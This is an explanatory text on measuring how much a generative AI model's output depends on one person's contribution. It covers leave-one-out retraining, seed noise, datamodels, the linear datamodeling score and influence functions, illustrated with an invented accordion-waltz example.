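# Measuring how much of an AI model's output comes from one person's contribution

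## What it means to trace an output to one person's work

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, music, images or code in response to a request. Its output depends on many people: the writers and musicians whose works the developer trained it on, the workers who rated its earlier answers, the people who wrote any documents the system looked up, and the person who typed the request. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how much of an output comes from one of these people, and they usually call this attribution. The word covers several different measurements, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

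### Training and generation

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report* (2025) illustrates this with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Most readers would guess that "foolishness" comes after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", and a good model gives that word a high probability.

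The weights start out as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them in a cycle that repeats many thousands of times. The training program takes a batch of text, runs the model on it, and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write out the usual loss as an average over the N tokens of a text:

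L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way:

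θ_new = θ_old − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Real training programs refine this rule, but the principle is the same.

Any one text contributes to only a few training updates, and it shares each of them with a great deal of other text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its main training stage covered 4 trillion tokens. A second stage covered 50 billion more in 23,852 updates, each on about two million tokens. A song lyric of 400 tokens would make up roughly one five-thousandth of the text used in a single update. Every later update would change the same parameters again, so nobody could inspect the finished model and identify the part that came from that lyric.

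Developers call the first and largest stage pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, with much the same arithmetic. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the same family, lists pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on judgments about which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes almost the same sequence for another open model, whose developers released a saved copy of the parameters from every major stage. Most companies publish nothing like this, so outsiders usually cannot check at which stage a contribution had its effect.

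Many music models work the same way, with sound in place of words. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, MusicGen and InspireMusic. In both, the central network predicts audio tokens one after another, and a separate decoder turns the tokens into a waveform. Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the central network and kept the other components fixed. Their scores therefore leave out everyone whose recordings went into building the decoder, which is easy to miss if the scores are read as a list of who contributed.

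To generate text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The parameters do not change during this process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different outputs, so what a model "would have produced" is a range of possible outputs.

Many systems also use retrieval, in which a search program finds documents related to the request and adds them to the model's input alongside the prompt. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes training data, which determines the parameters, from input context, which the model receives only during use.

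### What people contribute

Here, a contribution is an identifiable thing that a person supplied to the system. Most lawsuits concern works in the training data. A contribution can also be a label or a preference judgment. For example, an annotator marks one of two answers as better, and preference tuning changes the parameters to favour similar answers for every later user. A retrieved document or a prompt affects a single output without changing the parameters. An edit is made after the model generates text, when someone changes the text by hand or feeds a corrected draft back in.

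These differ greatly in how easy they are to test. Anyone with access to the system can delete a retrieved document from the input and run the model again in seconds, but deleting a work from the training data requires retraining the model. Some cases are mixed. Wührl and colleagues ask whether a retrieved document should earn the same credit when the model's parameters already held its information, and nobody has settled the question.

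### Presence, resemblance, dependence and share

People who ask whether an output "comes from" a work may be asking whether the work was used in training (presence), whether the output looks or sounds like it (resemblance), whether the output would have been different without it (dependence), or what fraction of the output is due to it (share). Wührl and colleagues separate the first three as alternative criteria that the parties to an agreement might choose, but share needs a separate rule.

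The answers can differ widely. In an invented example, Marta Lind records "Salt Road", a slow accordion waltz whose chorus uses an old folk melody. A developer trains a music model on a million recordings, including "Salt Road" and two hundred other versions of the melody. A user asks for a sad waltz about leaving a harbour, and the model generates "Grey Ferry", which has almost the same chorus as "Salt Road".

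"Grey Ferry" hardly depends on Lind's recording, even though the model was trained on it and any listener would hear the resemblance. If the developer had left out "Salt Road" and trained the model again, the two hundred other versions would have had the same effect, and the chorus would have been about as likely. Her share is undefined until someone chooses a rule for dividing credit. Measuring by removal gives almost no credit to her or to any other single performer, although removing all 201 recordings together would have made the chorus very unlikely. Splitting the credit equally gives her 1/201 of the credit for the melody, but doesn't settle how much credit the melody should get relative to the accordion sound, the words and the user's request.

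Suppose that the same training data contains a fast electronic track by Idris Bell, with no accordion and no waltz, and that it is the only recording whose description includes the word "harbour". The model learned from this track to link that word with minor keys. "Grey Ferry" sounds nothing like Bell's track, but it would have had a different mood if the track had not been in the training data. A version of the folk melody released after training would resemble "Grey Ferry" as closely as Lind's does, but could not have influenced it.

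Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, point out that rhythm, harmony and playing style recur across many tracks, so likeness cannot confirm that a system used a particular track. They add that confirmed use does not show that the track shaped the result. A raw similarity score can also mislead as a measure of likeness. When they tested two music generators on recordings from one training set, the outputs of both matched the style of the prompt recording about equally well (0.550 and 0.549). But the second generator's outputs also scored 0.121 against prompts from unrelated tracks, compared with 0.014 for the first, so part of their apparent match to the prompt came from sounding like each other. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on music generation in which similarity tracked estimated influence poorly on average, although the two agreed on the most influential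 recordings. Some similar recordings had a negative influence, meaning that their presence made the output less likely.

The economists Annie Liang and Jay Lu have built a theory on the same gap. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), they propose that an output should count as infringing a work if the system could not have generated it without that work. Let C be all the training works and g(C) everything that a system trained on C can generate. The outputs that depend on a work c are those in g(C) but not in g(C without c). "Grey Ferry" would pass this test with respect to Lind's work. Liang and Lu prove that if highly original works are exponentially rare, the fraction of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks to zero as the collection grows; if originality has a heavier tail, dependence can persist indefinitely. So other people's work partly determines whether an output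 depends on one person's. The definition is all or nothing, but a real model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so measured dependence comes in degrees.

It is hard to tell from a finished model whether a particular document was in its training data. Banaei and colleagues repeated the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B with added documents, flipping a coin to decide which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to insert. Among documents new to the model and inserted once, insertion raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 per token compared with the partner left out, which makes each token about 2 per cent more probable. This average effect is rarely enough to identify a particular document. Even with the ideal comparison, a model trained on identical data apart from the substitutions, the standard test caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a threshold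 that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also gained 0.0421 per token, apparently because related papers had been inserted, while insertion itself added only 0.0232. A model can become better at predicting someone's paper because it trained on papers by that person's colleagues.

Payment proposals generally base an author's share on training data attribution, a family of methods that score training examples by their effect on a given output. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) examines a scheme in which an outside body scores every training example for each generated token and pays the top k examples equally. An author's share is the fraction of those k places that the author's works occupy, averaged over the tokens. The shares add up to one because there are exactly k places to fill, so they would add up to one even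 if the scores were random. Removal effects, in contrast, do not in general add up to the whole.

### Turning the output into a number

To find out whether "Grey Ferry" depends on "Salt Road", someone has to compare two models, and the comparison needs a number because one song can't be subtracted from another. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the behaviour under study as a function that takes the model's weights and returns one number. The function must be differentiable, so that the effect of a tiny change in the weights can be calculated. Accuracy doesn't meet this requirement. A model either scores the grammatical sentence higher or it doesn't, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that a measure that jumps between right and wrong has no usable gradient.

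The usual choice is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output. For a model that generates token by token, it is a sum over the tokens:

log p(y | q) = Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with q for the prompt and y for the output. Take an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09 and its logarithm is −2.41. If a model trained without one contribution gives the second token a probability of only 0.1, the total falls to −3.10. The counterfactual effect of the contribution, meaning the difference between what the model does and what it would have done without it, is then 0.69 on this scale: the output has become half as likely.

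Log-likelihood is popular because it exists for any text, is closely tied to the training loss, and, as Han and colleagues note, can be computed exactly for token-by-token models. Diffusion models build an output by removing noise over many steps, so their log-likelihood isn't a simple sum over tokens, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the training loss instead.

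But log-likelihood measures only how probable one exact sequence is, not what the model would have produced instead. Without some contribution, the model might have generated "Grey Ferry" a semitone higher. The original sequence of audio tokens could then be far less likely, even though a listener would hardly notice the change. In a medical answer the opposite can happen, where a small shift in the total hides a change in the one word that matters. Some researchers therefore measure a narrower target. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log probability of the final answer alone, which suits a question with a final answer but can't be applied to a waltz.

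The logarithm also distorts the search for sources. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They compared the usual loss, −log p, with the log-odds, log[p/(1−p)], where p is the probability of the correct token. The gradient of the usual loss is (1−p) times the size of the log-odds gradient. For a token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence, the factor is 0.01, so the words the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the calculation. In one example, the usual loss ranked the true source document 582nd out of 1,000, and the log-odds ranked it first. Averaging over a whole document also obscured the sources, because the evidence was in a few tokens. In one hard test, a simple gradient method recovered 1 per cent of the true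 sources with the usual loss averaged over every token, and all of them with log-odds and only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. These were short invented facts with one-token answers, and the evidence for a melody or a prose style is not confined to a few tokens in this way.

A contribution may score high because it shares the output's format rather than its substance. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five sets of test questions in seven answer formats and compared the gradients of the loss on the answers. Gradients from different tasks with the same kind of answer format aligned strongly, with a corrected similarity near 0.4, while those from the same task in different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. This result covers fine-tuning examples and may not carry over to pretraining documents.

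In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry that a training text for a language model may score highly because of a feature that tends to accompany the one of interest. One of their remedies is to score each training text against two sentences that differ only in the feature of interest, then subtract one score from the other. For "Grey Ferry", that would mean comparing the generated chorus with a copy that has another melody. Someone would have to write that melody, and a different one would give a different number.

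### Who wants the answer

Rightsholders want payment, credit or both, and payment and credit require different evidence. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence can pay authors without tracing individual outputs, but an author's reputation grows only if readers learn whose work they are reading. For the licence fee, it may be enough to show that a work was in the training data. According to Keating and colleagues, however, some researchers, attribution companies and collective-management organisations want payment in proportion to a work's influence.

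Courts have so far looked mostly at copying and resemblance. Kim, Kim and colleagues report that in GEMA v. Suno (2026), a case between a German music rights society and a maker of music generators, a court of first instance found infringement where the model had memorized protected works and reproduced them in its outputs. The judgment is not yet final. Training data attribution scores measure something other than copying or resemblance. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which develops such scores, warns that they "alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation".

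Developers mainly want to measure dependence, so that they can find the examples behind a fault or choose better training data. They can accept a noisy score if it helps on average. An auditor who must decide whether a company trained on a particular collection needs to establish presence, which is easier for a collection than for a single author. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs of documents would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, if the auditor has a closely matched model for comparison.

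## Retraining the model without the contribution

The most direct way to find out whether "Grey Ferry" depends on "Salt Road" is to train the music model twice, once with Lind's recording and once without it, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the song. Researchers judge attribution methods that need less computation by how well they predict the result of this experiment. Hardly anyone runs it on a large model, because each comparison requires a complete training run. Even on small models the result is hard to interpret, because two models trained on the same data also differ, and that difference is usually larger than the effect of a single example.

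### The leave-one-out effect

Write D for the training data, z for one example in it, and f for the number that stands for the output, such as the log-likelihood of "Grey Ferry". The leave-one-out effect of z is

effect(z) = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without z)

A positive effect means the example made the output more probable. In the earlier three-token example, the effect is 0.69. The meaning of the sign varies between papers. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, and many papers use the loss, which falls when the log-likelihood rises.

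Removing an example also leaves a gap in the training schedule, which researchers handle in different ways. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) deleted the example from its batch, leaving that batch with seven examples instead of eight and the others unchanged. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) kept the total number of updates fixed however much data they removed. Other experiments fix the number of passes over the data, so a model that loses a quarter of its data also loses a quarter of its updates. The choice hardly matters when researchers remove one recording in a million, but when they remove a large publisher's whole catalogue, part of the measured effect could come from shorter training.

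The same subtraction works for a group of examples, but the group's effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. It can be larger, as with the 201 versions of the folk melody. It can also be smaller. If the model needs both a recording and its lyric sheet to produce a verse, it can't produce the verse when either one is removed, so each has the full effect and the sum counts it twice.

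### One particular model, or models on average

A training program sets the model's starting weights at random, shuffles the data, and often switches off random parts of the network during an update. A number called the seed controls these random choices, so a different seed produces a different model from the same data. The question "What would the model have done without this work?" can therefore be about what this particular model would have done if everything else in its training had stayed the same, or about what models trained without the work would do on average across different seeds.

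Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference exact. Suppose that a method predicts the value f̂ for a model trained on some altered dataset, and that the true value f varies with the seed. Writing E for the average over seeds, the expected squared error of the prediction is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can shrink the first term. The second term is the variation between seeds, which doesn't come from the data, so no attribution to the data can explain it. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the average across seeds, even when people use them to explain one model. To study a particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the data order and change only the data, which makes Var(f) zero. Their method predicts the result by tracing influence back through the training run.

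A songwriter who objects to a released model wants to know how much their songs affected that particular model, while a developer deciding whether to license a catalogue for the next model wants to know the average effect across training runs. An outsider can't answer the songwriter's question by retraining the model without the songs, because that would require the developer's exact seed, data order and software.

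Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the average leaves out too much. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and define a contribution's influence as the change in that distribution when the contribution is removed. They can measure this change as a shift in the average output, a change in its variance, or a Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply from each other.

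The rankings differ on real data too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of a concrete-strength dataset by their influence on a small network's predictions. The top tenth by average shift shared 47 per cent of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8 per cent with the top tenth by change in variance. A list of the "most influential" contributors would therefore depend heavily on which measure its compiler used.

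### One passage, followed to the end of training

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran the single-example experiment on a small language model, from random weights to the end of training. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds and four runs per seed. Each run used 2.5 billion tokens of web text and took about 9.8 hours. The four runs with the same seed were identical to the last bit through step 199 of 9,536, which the researchers confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. At step 200, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows of text in three of the four runs. The fourth run, the twin, kept the original row. All four then trained on the same data again.

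The replacement rows differed only in a passage of 194 tokens. One version told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer and whose full name occurred four times elsewhere in the training data. Another told an invented story about a session pianist, Gizmo Harrington, whose name occurred nowhere else. The third was random keyboard characters. To measure what a model had learned from the Nicol passage, Speck and Shepard compared the model trained on it with the one trained on the Harrington passage. They did the reverse for the Harrington passage. This cancels any effect that came only from replacing a row.

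Fifty steps later, each model predicted its own passage better than the other model did, by 0.0389 nats per token for Harrington and 0.0437 for Nicol. Nats are natural-log units, and differences of this size make each token about 4 per cent more probable on average. The advantage appeared with all eight seeds. By the final step, the differences were +0.0095 and −0.0093, neither statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.25 and p = 0.71).

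The strength of this second result depends on the smallest effect the experiment would have detected four times out of five, which Speck and Shepard put at 0.0249 nats for Harrington and 0.0792 for Nicol. The early Harrington effect was 1.6 times its threshold, so they would probably have seen it if it had lasted at full strength. The early Nicol effect was little more than half its threshold and could have lasted unnoticed. The evidence for forgetting therefore rests mainly on one invented passage, and on a measure the researchers added after seeing their main results. In the comparison they had registered in advance, they found no detectable difference between how the true and the invented passage changed the finished model (p = 0.509).

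These numbers are also compatible with a small lasting effect. Banaei and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.0221 per token after a single insertion, which is just below the lower of the two thresholds. Their model was about eight times larger, they trained it less after the insertions, and they averaged over many pairs of documents.

The null result makes it plausible that an obscure text that occurs once, early in a long training run, has little or no effect on how well the final model predicts that text. It does not show that a single work has no effect on a large model. Speck and Shepard tested only one model size and one exposure, very early in training, and a larger model might retain more of a passage it had trained on once. They also didn't test repeated text. The words of a famous song may appear on hundreds of web pages, and each exposure could renew what the model had begun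 to lose. The researchers list repeated insertions among the changes that would make an effect easier to detect.

The weights, however, changed a great deal. At the end of training, the straight-line distance between a model with a replaced row and its twin was 44.1 per cent of the distance between twins with different seeds, and random characters moved the weights as far as fluent prose did. To check whether the models also behaved differently, Speck and Shepard averaged the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how much the loss rose. By this measure, a model with a replaced row and its twin were only 3.0 per cent as far apart as twins with different seeds. Changing one row had altered the rest of training but produced a model that behaved much the same.

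Even an exact comparison of two otherwise identical runs includes drift unrelated to what the passage said, which makes it hard to isolate the passage's effect on one particular model. In the final models, the largest difference from the twin run was on a passage that the model being compared had never trained on.

### How many runs an answer takes

Averaging over seeds reduces the drift but requires training many models. Suppose that leaving out a work lowers the log-likelihood by 0.01 on average, and that the log-likelihood varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. With K models trained with the work and K without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/K). Reducing the standard error to half the size of the effect takes 800 models of each kind.

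Mlodozeniec and colleagues had the same problem when they retrained a small network on the concrete data, leaving out one example at a time. The measured effects barely correlated with the predicted ones in single runs, but the correlation approached 90 per cent when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. Earlier researchers had concluded from low correlations that attribution methods can't predict leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Their argument is convincing for a network that needs only 580 updates, but nobody will train a large language model hundreds of times for each work. In practice, a work may therefore have an effect that this method can't measure.

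Li and colleagues ran a more demanding check with a language model. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the fine-tuning 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They did these 51 runs with each of 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550. For each of 487 test passages, they averaged the effect of each removal over the seeds, ranked the removals by effect, and compared this ranking with those predicted by two methods based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for their own method, LoRIF (95 per cent interval 0.385 to 0.408), and 0.365 for an older one, LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377).

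These correlations are well above chance but too weak to rank individual contributors reliably. If both sets of numbers are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that more than a third of all pairs are in the wrong order. Noise remaining after 50 seeds may account for some of the shortfall. But the setting was favourable, because a passage has far more weight among 1,024 others than it would in pretraining.

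Removing passages in groups gives a stronger signal. Li and colleagues also trained the model on 232,585 passages after removing those LoRIF had ranked most helpful for a given test passage. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Removing the top 128 passages raised perplexity by 0.87, and removing the top 1 per cent raised it by 2.87. Removing the bottom 1 per cent lowered it by 0.68, which suggests that some training passages had made the test passages harder to predict. These averages cover only ten test passages and three seeds, and the models trained on less data also received fewer updates.

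### Datamodels

Another way to use retraining is to leave out large random parts of the data, many times over, and then work out by regression which examples mattered. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the training photographs, and recorded how strongly each classifier favoured the correct class for every test photograph. For each test photograph they then fitted a linear equation:

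predicted output = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if training photograph i was in the random half and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, so photographs with no clear effect get a weight of zero. The fitted equation is the datamodel for that test photograph. It predicts the result of training from which training photographs were included, without using the content of any picture.

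A plain sum works surprisingly well, given how complicated training is. On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of retrained classifiers. The researchers also used datamodels to choose which training photographs to remove. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 training photographs, or 0.4 per cent of the training set, made retrained classifiers give the wrong answer.

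A weight in a datamodel is roughly the average difference that an example makes when a random half of the other examples is missing, which is not the same as its leave-one-out effect. Suppose either of two recordings is enough to teach a model a certain chorus. Leaving out one changes nothing, because the other remains. Among models trained on random halves of the data, those with the first recording always learn the chorus, and those without it learn the chorus only if they have the second, which happens half of the time. The first recording's weight is therefore half of the full effect. If each model trained on 75 per cent of the data, the weight would fall to a quarter. Ilyas and colleagues trained models on 10, 20, 50 and 75 per cent and found that the most useful fraction varies from one setting to another. Varying the fraction is reasonable for a prediction tool, but it makes a contributor's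 number depend partly on the experimenter's choice.

The method takes too much computation to use on large models. One of these image classifiers took 17 seconds to train, but Speck and Shepard needed 9.8 hours for each small language model. At that rate, 300,000 runs would take one machine more than 330 years.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call datamodels an "oracle" that is often too expensive to consult, and they turned the same idea into a test for cheaper methods. The result of the test is the linear datamodeling score, and researchers compute it in four steps:

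1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half of the whole.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the output of interest.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs.

A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one. Researchers usually average the score over many outputs. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained the model between 5 and 100 times on each. They preferred this test to leave-one-out retraining, which they consider a problematic standard for neural networks. The third step assumes that a group's importance is the sum of its members' importance. Most attribution methods, including influence functions, make the same assumption,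 although it does not hold for the 201 folk recordings.

Because the seed also changes each retrained model's output, even a perfect method would score below 1. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds that the researchers average for each subset. The noise ratio λ is the variance of the output between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. The formula follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Seed noise is uncorrelated with the method's predictions, so it doesn't change the covariance. But it multiplies the variance of the outputs by 1 + λ/R, which divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R).

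For CIFAR-10, the median noise ratio was 3.43, so the seed changed the output more than the choice of training subset did. With one seed, √(1 + 3.43) is 2.10, and a perfect method would score 1/2.10, or about 0.48. With five seeds, √(1 + 3.43/5) is 1.30, and the perfect method would score 0.77. Even twenty seeds would raise this only to 0.92. The other two tasks that Vary and colleagues tested were much less noisy:

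| Task | Noise ratio λ | Best possible score, 1 seed | Best possible score, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10), training from random weights | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI), fine-tuning BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2), fine-tuning GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Converting to rank correlation, as Vary and colleagues do, changes the two CIFAR-10 figures to about 0.46 and 0.75. The language models probably had less noise because every run started from the same pretrained weights. If so, their low ratios are weak evidence about pretraining, which starts from random weights.

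Two methods with the same published score can therefore differ greatly in accuracy. An observed correlation of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.84 if the researchers used one seed per subset, and 0.52 if they used five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and correct for it, and they could reproduce the usual five-seed score with half to a fifth as many retrainings. The corrected score measures how well a method predicts the average of many models, and the correction does not make the method more accurate about any particular model.

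A method with a perfect score could still be wrong about how much a single example contributed. The score depends only on the order of the subsets, so multiplying all of a method's predictions by a thousand doesn't change it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that, in practice, some methods order the effects well but get their size wrong by a large factor. Adding a constant to every example's estimated effect doesn't change the score either, because the subsets are all the same size and every sum changes by the same amount. A method could therefore give every songwriter a positive effect, including those whose work made the output less likely, without lowering its score. And since one song is a single term in a sum over half of the training data, a large error about "Salt Road" would barely affect the score.

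## Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. Researchers calculate how fast the output changes when one training example counts for slightly more or less, then multiply that rate by the example's full weight to estimate the effect of removing it. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method works well for simple models, but for large language models researchers have to approximate it so heavily that it is often unclear what the scores measure.

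### Changing the weight of one example

Suppose that the training data contains N examples and that training minimizes their average loss, J(θ). Call the best parameters θ*. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + ε × loss(z; θ)

With ε = 0, nothing has changed. With ε = −1/N, the extra term cancels z's own term in the average, which amounts to removing z. The derivation, which Sindlinger and colleagues write out in full, finds how the best parameters move as ε changes:

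1. At a minimum the gradient is zero. If θ_ε minimizes the new total, then ∇J(θ_ε) + ε ∇loss(z; θ_ε) = 0.
2. This equation holds for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇loss(z; θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J.
3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇loss(z; θ*).
4. If f is the number that stands for the output, the chain rule gives df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z; θ*).
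5. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, which changes f by about −1/N times this rate. The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign:

effect(z) ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z; θ*)

The training gradient, ∇loss(z), describes how the example pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, equal pushes move the parameters 100 times as far in the flatter direction. The output gradient, ∇f, converts the movement into a change in the output.

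When f is the log-likelihood of an output, ∇f is minus the gradient of the output's loss, and the two minus signs cancel. An example therefore scores highly if, after the correction for curvature, it pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the output would.

### The mean of four numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which is also its output, and is trained on four examples, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the examples, so the trained model outputs 4.

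For the example 10, the training gradient is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so the Hessian is 1. The output is θ, so the output gradient is also 1. The estimated effect is −(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = 1.5. The actual effect is 2, because removing 10 lowers the output from 4 to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The estimate falls short because it uses a straight line to approximate the curve that the true output follows. With extra weight ε on the 10, the best parameter is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which equals 2 at ε = −1/4. The tangent to this curve at ε = 0 only falls to 2.5 at ε = −1/4. Put another way, removing the 10 also removes its contribution to the curvature of the loss, which the formula leaves in.

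For N numbers with mean m, removing x has a true effect of (x − m)/(N − 1) and an estimated effect of (x − m)/N. The estimate is therefore (N − 1)/N of the true effect, which is 75 per cent for four numbers and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. For a group of k numbers, the fraction is (N − k)/N, so the error can be large even in a large dataset if the group is large too. If one publisher supplied a quarter of the data, the estimate for its whole catalogue would be a quarter too low even in this simple model.

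The influence estimates for 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5, which add up to zero. This happens at any true minimum because the training gradients cancel out there, so influence estimates are not shares of an output.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction (otherwise H may have no inverse), and that the change is small enough for a straight-line approximation to be accurate. Neural networks usually break these assumptions, though the last sometimes holds. Developers generally stop training before it reaches a minimum. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, and it may curve downward in others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that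 the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and never has downward curvature for the usual losses. Researchers also add damping, a constant λ that increases the curvature equally in all directions so that none is flat. Damping changes the estimates even though the data is the same. In the four-number example, λ = 1 doubles the curvature and halves the estimate for the 10, from 1.5 to 0.75.

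Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They split its disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from random weights, but the formula describes a model that continues from its trained weights. The two can end at different minima.
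- **Damping.** It acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the original run stopped early, retraining to a minimum also finishes the job, which changes the model for reasons unrelated to the removed example.
- **The straight line.** This is the error in the four-number example.
- **The solver.** Software computes the inverse Hessian's effect only approximately.

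They measured these parts in networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the disagreement in every task. For most networks, the other two errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a good estimate of something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of taking the finished model and minimizing

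(1/N) Σ D(zᵢ) − (1/N) loss(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ stands for the trained parameters, and the Bregman divergence D(zᵢ) measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. The middle term favors parameters that fit z worse, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for this modified problem, rather than an approximation for the original one.

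A score for "Salt Road" therefore estimates what would happen to "Grey Ferry" if someone made the finished music model slightly worse at predicting Lind's recording while changing its other predictions as little as possible. Bae and colleagues point out that such a score can still help a developer find mislabelled or influential examples. It is weaker evidence about how the model would have turned out without the recording, because it leaves out any effect the recording had on the course of training.

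### Approximating the curvature

The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries, which makes it too large to store in practice, let alone invert.

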